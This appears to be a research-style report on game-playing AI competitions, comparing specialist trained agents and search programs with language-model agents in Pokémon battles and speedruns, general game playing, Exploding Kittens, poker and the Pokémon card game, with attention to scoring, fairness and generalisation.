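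During practice, from July to October, teams could create as many usernames as they liked. The organisers then reset the rankings and limited each team to one username for two weeks of qualifying. Eight teams per format reached the finals. Two places went to the teams with the highest Elo ratings and six to the next best on a Bradley–Terry rating, which is fitted to all of an agent's battles at once. The Bradley–Terry places required at least 250 battles, but teams whose agents were too expensive to play that many could still qualify on Elo.

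A win rate over 250 battles will usually be within about six percentage points of the agent's true rate against the same mix of opponents. That is precise enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to rank two similar agents reliably.

The finals were best-of-99 knockout matches, so the first agent to win 50 battles advanced. Long matches reduce the effect of luck, which is large in this game. An agent with a 55% chance of winning each battle would win a best-of-three match about 57% of the time and a best-of-99 match about 84% of the time.

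The organisers had a conflict of interest because they had built both PokéChamp and Metamon. They made their own agents ineligible for prizes. They also kept several strong ones private so that a team couldn't qualify by making small changes to a public agent. Even so, teams that had built on the public Metamon agents took 13 of the 16 places in the finals, so the starter material probably influenced which methods did well.

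The Emerald track instead required an agent to reach and defeat the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. Entrants could use any method as long as a neural network produced the final action, which would have ruled out a program like FoulPlay. The organisers also banned "heavy heuristics", meaning too much hand-written strategy. It isn't clear how much is too much, since their own example harness includes a standard route-finding algorithm.

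Each Emerald team had to describe its system in five parts. Karten and colleagues used the same five parts to compare earlier projects. The table does this for Claude Plays Pokémon, a community-built harness, and for their own harness, both as they stood around mid-2025.

| Part | What it covers | Claude Plays Pokémon | PokéAgent harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | What the agent receives about the game | Screen, location, walkable tiles, team statistics | Screen, map, team, bag |
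| Tools | What it can call on during play | Route-finder, knowledge base | Route-finder, memory, progress summaries and others |
| Memory | What it keeps beyond the current prompt | Summaries in files, knowledge base | Knowledge base, recent actions |
| Feedback | How it finds out that something went wrong | The model acts and sees the result | Separate agents review the results |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training on Pokémon | None | None |

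The PokéAgent Challenge organisers originally planned to use these descriptions to calculate an adjusted score. After community feedback, they based the main Emerald ranking only on progress, time and number of actions. The descriptions counted only towards separate judges' prizes, which could reward a light harness. This made the ranking simpler and less subjective, but an agent with a lot of Pokémon-specific help could finish above a more general one.

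### Strength in a known game, or skill in an unknown one

The PokéAgent battling track mainly measured strength in two known games, although the NeurIPS abstract, *The PokéAgent Challenge*, presents it as a test of generalisation and strategic reasoning. Agents did face new opponents and unfamiliar teams, but every entrant knew both rule sets months ahead and could train on them.

The General Game Playing competitions took nearly the opposite approach. They ran every year from 2005 to 2016, and no program was given its games in advance. Before each match, the server sent every program the rules in a formal logical language. One rule of noughts and crosses, for example, is that a player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. The message also gave each program its role and two time limits. In one 2005 example, the program had 90 seconds to prepare and then 30 seconds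 for each move. If a program didn't answer in time, the server picked a legal move for it.

The server didn't give the name of the game or the opponent. For the 2007 contest, AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2007) announced about 80 matches per program over four rounds of previously unseen games.

A network trained only on chess would have been useless here, and so would a hand-written scoring function like the one in FoulPlay, because nobody could write it before seeing the rules. Monte Carlo tree search became popular because it lets a program judge a position by playing random moves to the end of the game and counting the results. These programs were generalists in an important sense, although none was a large language model. A fair test of generality should include them, because there is little reason to call a language model the better generalist if it plays a new game worse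 than a simple search does.

The contests also had fairness problems. Kowalski and Szykuła report in *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* that entrants could use any hardware, so a program on one laptop might play another on a cluster of computers. Programs also communicated over the internet and usually replied a few seconds early in case of delays, which put distant teams at a disadvantage when the time limit was only 15 to 30 seconds. The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014 and used simple arcade-style games, avoided these problems by running entrants' code centrally, but they had to write it in Java or Python.

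The annual competition stopped after 2016, when it had largely achieved its aim of encouraging research. *The International General Game Playing Competition*, a 2013 review, credits it with renewing interest in general approaches to game playing. The competition's original rule language could describe only games without chance or hidden information, which excluded poker and Pokémon battles. Later versions of the language added both features.

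A modern version would need newly invented games, because a language model might recognise chess from its rules even without the name. Some recent contests keep whole games secret. ARC Prize's *ARC‑AGI‑3 Preview Agent Competition* in 2025 had three public games and two hidden ones.

### The Orak challenge

The 2025 Orak Game Agent Challenge fell between these two approaches. Park and colleagues' benchmark connects language models to all 12 of its games through one interface, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give models access to outside software. Under the guidelines, entrants should keep the same structure across games, such as reasoning, then planning, then using a particular tool. The games range from Street Fighter III to the courtroom adventure Ace Attorney, and each has its own measure of success.

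The challenge used four of those games and combined the results into one score. It had a track for models with up to 10 billion parameters and another with no size limit. Entrants could practise on a public version of each game, but the final evaluation included hidden variations. AIcrowd's *Announcement* set out what the variations could change, and its *Final Results & Winner Announcement* gave the weights used in the combined score.

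| Game | Weight | What the hidden tests could change |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Red | 0.30 | Map coordinates; names of Pokémon, characters and skills |
| StarCraft II | 0.30 | Map; the opponent's race, difficulty and strategy |
| Super Mario | 0.15 | Layout of the level |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.15 | Size of the board |

The weights add up to 0.90 instead of 1, and the published totals use them without rescaling, so a perfect agent would have scored 0.90. The winner of the open track scored 0.020 in 2048, zero in Super Mario, 0.143 in Pokémon and 1.000 in StarCraft II. Multiplying these scores by their weights gives 0.003 + 0 + 0.043 + 0.300 = 0.346, which matches the published total.

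The missing 0.10 probably belonged to a fifth game. In *Need to Update Content Information*, an entrant pointed out that the rules page still mentioned Street Fighter III after the organisers had removed the game. Dividing every total by 0.90 would correct the scale without changing anyone's rank.

The weight given to each game affects the ranking. In the small-model track, the second-place team scored 0.333 in StarCraft II and nothing in the other games, while the third-place team scored 0.181 in 2048 and 0.236 in Super Mario. If all four games had counted equally, those two teams would have swapped places. In the open track, the winner got about 87% of its points from StarCraft II. An agent can therefore do well on an average over several games while being good at only one of them.

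The hidden tests seem to have made a large difference. In *Question on Scoring*, an entrant wrote that the top team on the small-model track had a perfect 1.0 in all four games on the public leaderboard. The track's eventual winner scored 0.185. Some of this drop could have other causes, because the organisers also disqualified teams, corrected the Pokémon scoring and gave zero for games in which an agent hardly used its language model. But hard-coding routes or coordinates was one of the grounds for disqualification, so some entrants had tied their agents to the public versions of the games.

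The minimum for language-model use was meant to stop ordinary programs from doing most of the playing, but it didn't exclude specialist training. AIcrowd did not restrict prompts or fine-tuning data, and it allowed only one outside tool, a calculator. One entrant had trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the games, recorded its play and put lessons from those recordings into the language model's prompt. The organisers accepted this and said they would rely on the hidden tests to expose agents that had only learned the public versions of the games.

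So the challenge tested language-model agents on new levels, opponents and board sizes, but not on new games. It also can't show which kind of agent generalises better, because a specialist without a language model couldn't compete.

### A table of agents and games

A direct test would run both kinds of agent on the same set of games and keep part of the set hidden. The organisers would publish one game and a few opponents, and entrants could train agents or build harnesses however they liked. Entrants would then submit their agents and could make no further changes to code or prompts. The organisers would reveal new opponents, a changed rule set and a newly invented game only after all agents were submitted.

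Here is an invented example. Each number is the percentage of games that an agent wins against the organisers' opponents in that column.

| Agent | Known game, known opponents | Known game, held-out opponents | Held-out rule set | Held-out game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist network | 90 | 80 | 55 | 0 (cannot play) |
| Same training method, with one day to retrain | 90 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Language model with a standard harness | 60 | 58 | 55 | 50 |

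The first column shows only strength in a known game, where the specialist network is far ahead. Against new opponents, the specialist drops ten points and the language model two, but the specialist still wins many more games. Under the changed rules, the two are level. Only the language model can play the new game.

These numbers could support different conclusions about which agent generalises better. The language model keeps more of its original strength in every held-out column, but an agent that moves at random would also keep nearly all of its strength, because it has almost none to lose. Competitions should therefore report both how well each agent plays after the change and how much strength it has lost.

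An overall average would be misleading here, because the winner would depend on how many columns of each type the organisers had chosen. The specialist network and the language model both average about 56% across the four columns. If the organisers added a second new game with the same results as the first, the specialist's average would drop to 45% and the language model's only to about 55%.

The middle row separates a trained network from the method that produced it. In this example, the method does better than the language model on the new rules and the new game, but it needs a day of training for each. For a fair comparison, the language model should have the same day to play practice games and write notes, or to write a program that plays for it. The organisers would also need to report the resources each side used.

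A table like this needs a lot of games. Even with 250 games per cell, the language model's drop from 60% to 58% could easily be luck. The language model's row alone would take 1,000 games, which would cost about $1,250 at the price Karten and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2 in Pokémon battles. The organisers would also need new hidden columns for each contest, because entrants can train on the old ones once they are public.

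## What happened when both kinds entered the same contest?

Specialists won both tracks of the PokéAgent Challenge, the battles and the Emerald race. More than 100 teams took part. The organisers, Karten and colleagues, concluded that specialist methods outperform general-purpose language models at these tasks. The battling results support that conclusion fairly well for the models of 2025. The racing results support it less well, because a language model helped build the winning agent and the ranking counted agents' thinking time.

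### The battling results

In the first-generation format, PA-Agent won the final against 4thLesson by 50 games to 28. In the ninth-generation format, Mariglia's search program FoulPlay beat an agent called Q by 50 games to 14. Both winners had also finished first among the entrants in the two-week qualifying stage, when teams played about 35,000 battles, so they probably didn't win the knockout just by luck.

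No language-model agent reached the finals in either format. Thirteen of the 16 places went to teams that had extended reinforcement-learning agents released by the organisers. FoulPlay took two more, as the top entrant in the ninth-generation format and the eighth in the first-generation one. The remaining place went to Porygon2AI, a reinforcement-learning agent that its developer had built independently. The judges gave a separate award to the team August for the best entry that relied purely on a language model.

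Many entrants finished only slightly above the best agent the organisers had released, which suggests they had improved on it only a little. Kadabra3, one of the organisers' private Metamon networks, came first overall in the first-generation qualifier, ahead of PA-Agent, and second in the ninth-generation qualifier, behind FoulPlay.

FoulPlay's results differed a lot between two rule sets of the same game. This may be because first-generation battles hide the opponent's species until they appear, and FoulPlay depends on good guesses about the opposing team. The opposition may also have been stronger under first-generation rules, where Kadabra3 has an estimated GXE against people of 80%, compared with 64% under ninth-generation rules. A first place in this contest shows strength in one game, and sometimes under only one of its rule sets.

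### How PA-Agent trained

PA-Agent's network is derived from Metamon's and, like it, plays without searching ahead. The team first trained it on the recorded human battles that come with Metamon. They then had different versions of the network play each other, added those games to the data and trained again. They did this for six rounds, reducing the share of human battles in the training data from 100% to 10%.

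Their reason was that human battles contain many poor decisions. A new network can learn a lot from an average player, such as which types beat which. Once the network plays better than most of the recorded players, it has less to learn from them. Metamon's critic already filters out some bad moves, but it makes mistakes, so removing most of the weaker games probably helped.

This training also suited the contest. An earlier Metamon agent had improved unevenly against people after training on games against copies of itself, but PA-Agent only had to beat other programs, many of them also based on Metamon. Its GXE of 80.35% in qualifying estimates its chance of winning against those programs, so it isn't comparable with the 80% that Kadabra3 achieved against people.

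PA-Agent's developers also used a tournament to choose its Pokémon teams. They collected teams from Smogon, Metamon's files and other community sources, tried them against more than 50 line-ups and kept those that won over 60% of their games. Some of PA-Agent's success may come from these teams rather than its choice of moves, and the contest results don't separate the two effects.

Both losing finalists had also started from the organisers' agents. 4thLesson's developers took SyntheticRL-V2, the best public Metamon network for the first-generation format, and trained it on another 1.3 to 1.4 million games. About 800,000 of these were battles among the 19 agents the organisers had supplied. Q's developers trained a smaller network in two stages. The network first played rule-based bots to learn basics such as type match-ups, then played a fixed expert "coach" and earlier versions of itself.

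### The race through Pokémon Emerald

Six of the 22 valid entries in the race passed all 15 milestones. The table shows four of them, along with the organisers' best result and two human times.

| Player | What chose the moves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert speedrunner | Human | 18 minutes |
| Heatz (1st) | Networks trained for the route | 40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | Networks trained for the route | 1:14:43 |
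| Average player | Human | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys (3rd) | Language model with a harness | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest (5th) | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a harness | 2:04:29 |
| Organisers' harness | Gemini 3 Flash | about 2:24:00 on average |

Only the top two entries, which used trained networks, finished faster than the average human. The other four finishers all used language models.

Heatz is a specialist, but a language model did much of the work of making it. The model divided the route into smaller goals and wrote a program for each one. The developer, Junik Bae, then trained networks to copy and improve on these programs. In the final run, the networks found shorter paths, skipped unnecessary battles and moved through menus faster than the original programs.

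The runner-up, Hamburg PokéRunners, is a better example of reinforcement learning used on its own. Its networks received a small grey image of the screen, the player's position and a list of the places and milestones reached so far. The team rewarded progress, exploration and useful actions in battle. Every penalty they tried, such as one for each step, made the agent so cautious that it stopped advancing. They lacked the resources to train one large network, so they trained several small ones and combined them for the run. Skills didn't carry over well from one network to another, even within the opening of one game, and attempts to reuse them helped mainly with basic navigation.

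Hamburg finished about 15 minutes ahead of Anthonys, the best pure language-model entry, which is a small lead given how widely single runs vary. In the organisers' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes with the same harness. If each team had made another attempt, Anthonys could easily have come second. Heatz's lead is too large for this variation to explain.

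Deepest took only 649 actions, the fewest of the six finishers, while Heatz took 1,608. Deepest still came fifth because it averaged about 11.5 seconds per action, against 1.5 for Heatz, and the game kept running while an agent chose its next action. Deepest's developers allowed Gemini 512 tokens of reasoning for routine decisions and 2,048 for difficult ones. Generating those tokens takes time, whereas a small trained network can respond almost immediately.

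In *PokéAgent Challenge (NeurIPS 2025)*, Kondhalkar (2025) describes a University of Hamburg project that set out to compare language models with reinforcement learning on this track. Slow agents were at a disadvantage because the contest's clock kept running while they stood still. Kondhalkar notes, though, that Emerald itself seems to suit slow language models, because battles are turn-based and nothing bad happens in the game to a player who stands still.

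The number of actions isn't a perfect measure of good decisions either. The organisers counted one action each time an agent sent button presses to the game, even if it sent several at once. Deepest had a route-finding tool that could plan a whole walk, so one of its actions could probably cover more ground than one of Heatz's.

### What the harness contributed

The language-model entries relied on a lot of software and advice specific to the game. Anthonys' developer split the route into seven phases with separate instructions for each. His harness read the map from the game's memory, calculated paths and pressed preset buttons to exit confusing menus. Deepest's developers gave their agent a guidebook and pictures of important buildings, but no hidden map data. The guidebook recommended choosing Mudkip as the first Pokémon, for example, because Mudkip has an advantage over the first gym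 leader's Rock types.

In the tests that Karten and colleagues published in March 2026, frontier models without a harness made almost no progress, because they wandered, repeated actions that had already failed or got stuck in conversations with game characters. They were particularly bad at judging positions from the screen. Even this short part of Emerald takes thousands of steps and involves returning to earlier places, so a model has to recognise where it is, remember what it has tried and keep working towards the right goal.

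A good harness can matter more than a newer model. Deepest, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, finished about 20 minutes faster than the organisers' agent averaged with the newer Gemini 3 Flash, though this compares a single submitted run with an average, so the difference could partly be luck. Giving the organisers' agent access to a wiki sometimes made it play worse, because it found contradictory advice or followed instructions for a different version of the game.

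By May 2026, the strongest models could get through the opening with much less help. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the screen, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a general prompt, but no route-finder, stored notes or walkthrough. In 24-hour runs of Emerald, it reached a median of 98% of the milestones on a list of 31, whereas the contest used 15. The text map probably helped a good deal, since the researchers included it to compensate for the models' poor spatial reasoning. With the same minimal interface, the smaller Gemini Flash reached 77% of the milestones and Flash-Lite reached 20%.

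The researchers then let the models build their own harness during play. Every so often, the model reviewed its recent actions for problems such as walking in circles, rewrote its instructions, notes and helper programs, and carried on from the same point in the game. With this method, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached every milestone, and its median cost fell from $215 to $130. Results with Flash varied a lot from run to run. Flash-Lite got worse, reaching between 3% and 13% of the milestones, so a model must already be fairly capable to benefit.

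A harness that experts built by hand still needed fewer button presses, mainly because it handled gyms and long battles better. The study measured button presses and cost rather than time, so it didn't test whether the models could compete with Heatz on speed.

### How well the organisers' conclusion holds up

The most obvious problem with the battling results is that language-model agents lost some games because of the time limit. But they also played badly. According to Karten and colleagues, weaker models often followed a small mistake with several more and lost games they could still have won. Slowness and bad play were sometimes the same problem, as in one battle where Qwen-3-14B kept rechecking damage calculations and type match-ups until it ran out of time for the turn.

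The organisers responded by adding the Extended Timer ranking. Among the 14 language models in their published results, longer reasoning didn't reliably lead to a higher place. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with very short answers, ahead of GPT-5.2, which wrote much more. MiniMax M2.5 produced the most text, about 6,200 tokens per turn, and came tenth. This is weak evidence about the value of extra time, because the models differ in many other ways and some played few games. Judging by the cost figures, MiniMax played only about 11.

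The organisers' published GXE figures for language models also come only from games against other language models, so they can't show how much of the gap to the specialists would close with more time.

A second objection is that the released agents influenced what people entered. The best public Metamon network for the first-generation format already had a GXE of 77% against people, so a team that wanted a prize had a good reason to improve that network instead of starting something new. Practice was also much cheaper with a trained network than with a language model that costs money on every turn. If few strong teams put much work into language models, the absence of those models from the finals is weaker evidence about their potential.

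The organisers point out that they had also released a language-model agent, PokéChamp. They see the success of teams using Metamon as a sign that it was an effective starting point, not an unfair advantage. FoulPlay's win is better evidence for their conclusion, because FoulPlay was not built on the released agents. The race also helps to answer the objection, because trained networks took the top two places even though the starter kit on the PokéAgent Challenge website was designed around a language model.

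The organisers also developed both Metamon and PokéChamp, and that concern is harder to dismiss. They made the awards fairer by barring their own agents from prizes and keeping several strong ones private, but many of the agents on the qualifying ladder were still Metamon networks. Teams such as 4thLesson had trained on hundreds of thousands of games by related networks, which probably gave them an advantage over entrants that had never practised against Metamon.

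The organisers had an agent of each kind in the contest, so they had no simple reason to favour specialists. But they had expected language models to struggle. Their abstract for *The PokéAgent Challenge* starts from the premise that frontier models adapt poorly to strategic opponents and unfamiliar situations.

The specialists' advantage in battling looks real for the models and time limits of 2025, though we can't tell from the contest how large it would have been with more time. In the race, the advantage depends more on the measure. A trained network finished in the shortest time, while a language model used the fewest actions.

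Neither track settles which kind generalises better. Zhuo and colleagues argue that agents like Metamon are vulnerable to situations missing from their training data, where a language model could use its general knowledge. The battling track was a poor test of this claim, because teams could train on both rule sets in advance.

Outside the contest, language models have also covered much more of the Pokémon series than Heatz, whose developer trained it for one stretch of one game. In the Gemini Plays Pokémon project, which Karten and colleagues describe in the May paper, Gemini models finished Pokémon Blue, Yellow Legacy in a hard mode, and Crystal between May and November 2025. People improved the harness as they watched the models play, but from Yellow Legacy onwards the models also built many of their own tools. These results are evidence that the models can play a range of similar games,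 though they had a great deal of time and help.

### Results with newer models

No published results appear to put language models from late 2026 against the contest's best specialists. The closest recent evidence on racing comes from a different Pokémon game. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues gave several models the same general-purpose coding harness and had them race to the first badge in Pokémon Blue.

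Claude Opus 5 reached that point in 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6-Sol took about 79 minutes and Grok 4.6 about 2 hours 13 minutes. Kimi K3 stalled much earlier, when the player receives the Pokédex. The human record is about 11 minutes. Opus 5 took roughly four times as long, partly because its whole team fainted twice, which sends the player back to an earlier place.

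In the 2025 contest, Heatz took 2.2 times as long as the expert human, and the organisers' best language-model harness took about eight times as long. Comparing Opus 5 with these results is not a reliable way to tell whether it has halved the gap, because Blue and Emerald are different games, and Fujinuma and colleagues counted frames of play instead of time on the clock.

Another test didn't require the models to read the screen or react. Each model received a recording of the button presses from Opus 5's run and had 200 turns to edit it, replay it and see how long it took. Kimi K3 made the largest improvement, about 24%, mostly by avoiding one of the two defeats, but its run still took around three times as long as the human record. Slow reactions and poor vision therefore can't be the only reasons that language models trail the best human speedrunners.

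The newest evidence on battling is thinner. *Multi-agent LLM coordination in a Pokémon 2v2 environment* (Grabner, October 2026) states that specialists still outplay general language models in PokéAgent battles, but bases this on the March paper rather than new games. In Grabner's own experiment, two copies of Qwen3.8-27B played as partners against a bot that always tries to do the most damage. They won 64% of their battles when they could talk freely and 42% when they couldn't talk at all. Qwen3.8-27B is fairly small, so a frontier model might do much better, but the bot is a very simple opponent compared with FoulPlay or Metamon.

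The specialists have also improved since the contest. Metamon's estimated GXE against human players in the ninth-generation format rose from 64% with Kadabra3 in September 2025 to 71% with a new network, Kakuna, in December. A language model that could now beat the 2025 finalists might still lose to the best current specialists.

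## What do card games, poker and bluffing games show?

The time limit in the 2025 Pokémon contest put slow agents at a disadvantage, and every team used its own harness, so it is hard to tell how much of the specialists' lead came from choosing better moves. Exploding Kittens, a card game much simpler than Pokémon, gives a cleaner comparison. In November 2026, Ananda Kumar published matches in which trained networks and two language models received the same information and the same list of legal moves.

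### Exploding Kittens

Each of the two players starts with eight cards, including one Defuse. The other 35 cards form a draw pile that contains one Exploding Kitten. On each turn, a player can play some cards and must then draw one. A player who draws the Exploding Kitten without a Defuse loses. Many cards help a player avoid a dangerous draw. For instance, Skip ends a turn without drawing, and See the Future shows the next few cards. Nope cancels whatever the opponent has just played.

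The strongest move uses a card called Attack. Playing it ends the player's turn without a draw and makes the opponent take two turns in a row. An opponent who also has an Attack can play it to send back all the turns still owed, plus two more, which Ananda Kumar calls stacking. Suppose 20 cards remain in the pile, neither player has a Defuse and nobody knows where the Exploding Kitten is. A player who owes two turns and draws on both has a 10% chance of losing. If that player stacks an Attack instead, the opponent owes four turns, and drawing on all four carries a 20% chance of losing.

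Ananda Kumar first used five learning algorithms to train five teachers against a random player. In most versions of the experiment, a larger network then learned to copy a set of teachers. One such copy was rated 101 Elo points below its best teacher, so its later strength came mainly from the last stage of training, another 1.25 million games against a pool of opponents.

In most versions, that pool contained teachers and other fixed opponents, along with frozen copies of the network itself, and it gained a new copy every 10,000 games. The program usually picked an opponent with a probability proportional to

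x × (1 − x)

where x is the network's recent average score against that opponent. An evenly matched opponent gets a weight of 0.25, and one that the network beats nine times in ten gets 0.09. The aim is to spend more time on close games, which teach the network more.

The network played 64 games in a row against each chosen opponent. For all 20 of the agents that later faced the language models, the algorithm then scored each game as

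(R − μ) ÷ σ

where R is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, μ is the average result over the 64 games, and σ is their standard deviation. If the network wins 48 of the 64, each win scores about +0.58 and each loss about −1.73. The algorithm uses that one score for every move in the game. An expected win therefore changes the network only a little, while an unexpected loss changes it a lot.

Each of the 20 agents played 200 games against each of two open language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B, which both have about 30 billion parameters. Software turned the networks' 512 input numbers into plain text without adding or removing information. When a model chose an illegal move, the software played a random legal one instead. This happened 21 times in Gemma's 135,319 moves and never in Qwen's, so illegal moves can't explain the results.

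| Player | Wins against the 20 trained agents | Wins against a random player | Wins against a hand-written bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents, on average | – | 90% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.3% | 66% | 84% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.5% | 50% | 74% |

Qwen only broke even with a player that picks moves at random, and the trained agents beat both about equally often. Gemma was clearly better than random but lost heavily to the trained agents. Luck matters so much in this game that even the best trained agent lost about 6% of its games to the random player, so a win rate of around 90% is close to the highest anyone could expect.

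The hand-written bot is a poor benchmark. Both language models and all 20 trained agents did better against it than against the random player, which suggests that its rules make it play worse than choosing moves at random.

The two sides differed most in how often they stacked Attacks, the strongest move in the game. When the trained agents played each other, they stacked 31.9% of their Attacks. Gemma stacked 3.7% and Qwen 0.6%, even though the prompt stated the rule word for word. The random player stacked 5.5% to 6.8% of its Attacks, so Qwen stacked less often than it would have by chance.

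These percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because players can stack only when they already owe turns, and that depends on how often the opponent attacks. The random player attacks a lot, and 104 of Gemma's 246 stacked Attacks came in games against it. Against the trained agents alone, Gemma's rate was 2.4% and Qwen's was 0.4%. Differences in how often the two could stack seem very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

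Qwen's written reasoning covers the odds of drawing the Exploding Kitten well, so the model could follow the game. It apparently didn't work out how valuable the stacking rule was. Nobody told the trained agents that stacking was strong either, but they had more than a million games to find out. The language models had only the rules, with no practice games and no way to write notes for later games. The experiment is therefore a fair test of zero-shot play, but weaker evidence of how well a language model could play after a day's practice.

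The set-up may also have affected the result. The text described only the present state of the game, so neither side could study an opponent's earlier choices, which language models might do well. A network, on the other hand, had always moved first in training but moved second in half of the test games. Moving first is a big advantage in this game, as the first player wins 63.4% of games between trained agents.

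The main limitation is that Ananda Kumar tested no frontier language model. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. A much stronger model might notice the value of stacking from the rules alone.

It is also unclear how good the trained agents are, since Exploding Kittens has no established expert program to measure them against. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) note in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* that trained agents for games like this beat a random opponent more than 99% of the time and only tie with copies of themselves, so neither test reveals much about their strength. For Gin Rummy, they had a strong hand-written expert, which beat every agent they trained in 70% to 99% of games. Ananda Kumar's agents may have similar weaknesses that did not show up in games against small language models or other trained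 agents.

### A poker league without a poker specialist

Poker has very strong specialists, including Libratus. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. A player can win by having the better hand at the end or by making the opponent fold. Before each hand, one player must bet a "small blind" and the other a "big blind" twice as large.

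Ten language models played the same form of poker in Game Arena, a platform built by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents the poker benchmark as a test of how well frontier models handle risk and uncertainty. Teams could not enter their own agents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues selected models from five companies, as of February 2026, and gave them the same harness, with no extra training, tools or outside information. These rules suit a comparison of language models, but they meant that no specialist poker agent took part.

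The harness gave the models far more history than the Exploding Kittens players had. The models played sets of 100 hands and could read everything that had happened earlier in the set. After every hand, they also saw the opponent's private cards, even after a fold, when poker players would not normally see them. The organisers revealed these cards so that the models could work out each other's habits faster. Professional players helped to write the prompt, which told the models to start from equilibrium play and depart from it only to exploit a weakness.

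Both players began each hand with 100 big blinds, so a loss in one hand didn't affect the next. A model had up to an hour for each decision and had to work out which bets were legal. If it tried two illegal actions in a row, the harness checked for it, or folded if there was a bet to call. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, and the organisers used every deal twice, with the two models' cards swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

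The usual measure of success is the number of big blinds a player wins per 100 hands. The table also shows how often each model chose to put money into the pot and how often it folded its big blind when the opponent opened with a raise.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Hands in which it chose to bet or call | Folds to an opening raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96% | 8% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 89% | 22% |
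| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 83% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 87% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 69% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 55% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 81% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90% | 21% |

GPT-5.2 is clearly the best of the ten models. It won more than half of its 100-hand matches against every other model. Its score has a margin of error of about seven big blinds either way, and that range doesn't overlap with any other model's. Among the weaker models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded too many hands before the shared cards were dealt, and GPT-5 mini bet on almost all its hands but lacked the skill to play them well later.

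GPT-5.2 also bet on almost everything, so aggression alone doesn't explain the ranking. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that much of the difference comes from decisions made after the shared cards begin to appear.

### Why the poker table can't show the gap to specialists

The ten scores add up to zero, because every chip one model wins is lost by another. A score therefore depends heavily on who else is in the league. GPT-5 mini's losses added an average of about 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to the scores of the other nine models. Grok 4, which beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches, probably gained more than that. Grok 4 came third despite having a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

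Libratus beat its four professional opponents by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2's margin was three times as large, but this doesn't mean it plays better than Libratus, because its opponents were much weaker. One of them, GPT-5 mini, lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands. It would have lost only 75 by folding every hand, since a player who always folds loses the small blind half the time and the big blind half the time.

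If a specialist joined the league, researchers would need the results of its direct matches to measure the gap between it and the language models, because a model could lose to the specialist and still have a higher average score. Suppose a program that plays close to equilibrium won 30 big blinds per 100 hands from each of the ten models. GPT-5.2's average would fall only to about 39, so it would still finish above the program. This could happen because an equilibrium program doesn't try to win as much as possible from weak players.

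For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the models in Game Arena play the engine Stockfish at several skill levels, which shows approximately how the models' ratings compare with those of other programs. Their poker results include no similar match.

Another method is to compare a model's choices with those of a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play. PokerBench, an earlier benchmark, contains 11,000 poker situations with solver answers. Game Arena's analysis, a looser comparison, found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded many starting hands that solvers usually play. Comparing individual decisions removes the luck of the cards, so researchers need far fewer hands, and it also shows where a model goes wrong.

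Departing from a solver's strategy can make money against weaker opponents. Grok 4 answered an opening raise with another raise 57% of the time, often with very poor cards, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute much of its success to playing this way against weaker opponents. A solver comparison would probably count many of these raises as errors, even though they made money. The comparison mainly shows how a model would do against an opponent good enough to exploit its errors.

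Libratus would probably have beaten most of these models easily, given the faults in their play. It is much less clear how GPT-5.2 would have done against it, and the league can't settle the question. The league's ten models also don't include newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### The Pokémon card game

The Pokémon Company's *The Pokémon Trading Card Game AI Battle Challenge* describes a larger contest, held on Kaggle in the summer of 2026, for agents that play the Pokémon card game. The card game has different rules from the video-game battles. Each player builds a 60-card deck in advance, then uses it to bring out Pokémon, strengthen them and attack the other side. Neither player can see the other's hand.

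Between 16 June and 17 August, a team could submit up to five agents a day. The agents played each other automatically, with ten minutes each per match, and a live table ranked them. One entrant, cosmiccreature, reports in *Cosmic's PTCG Competition #1/?* that each agent played roughly 20 to 50 games a day. A win rate over 50 games can easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low, so teams needed several days to tell whether a small change had helped.

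The contest's rules allowed almost any method, but the hardware and upload limit made it very hard to enter a language model. Agents ran on a weak computer without a graphics processor. *pkm-cabt-ppo*, a set of agents that another entrant published, gives the upload limit as about 197 MiB. That is room for only about 400 million parameters, even if they are heavily compressed to four bits each. Gemma-4-31B has around 75 times as many.

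Language models could still help to write the agents. The entrant cosmiccreature links to several write-ups by people who used language models for nearly all their work. So the contest was mostly between specialist agents, some of which were written by general models.

The four simple agents that the organisers supplied as starting points gave each legal action a priority and chose the action with the highest. Setting these priorities is difficult because attacking is usually the most valuable action in a turn but also ends it, so the agent should do everything else first. In one game that cosmiccreature watched, an agent used four cards to obtain a card called Boss's Orders, then played another card that shuffled Boss's Orders back into the deck. The agent had evaluated each step separately, with no plan for the whole turn.

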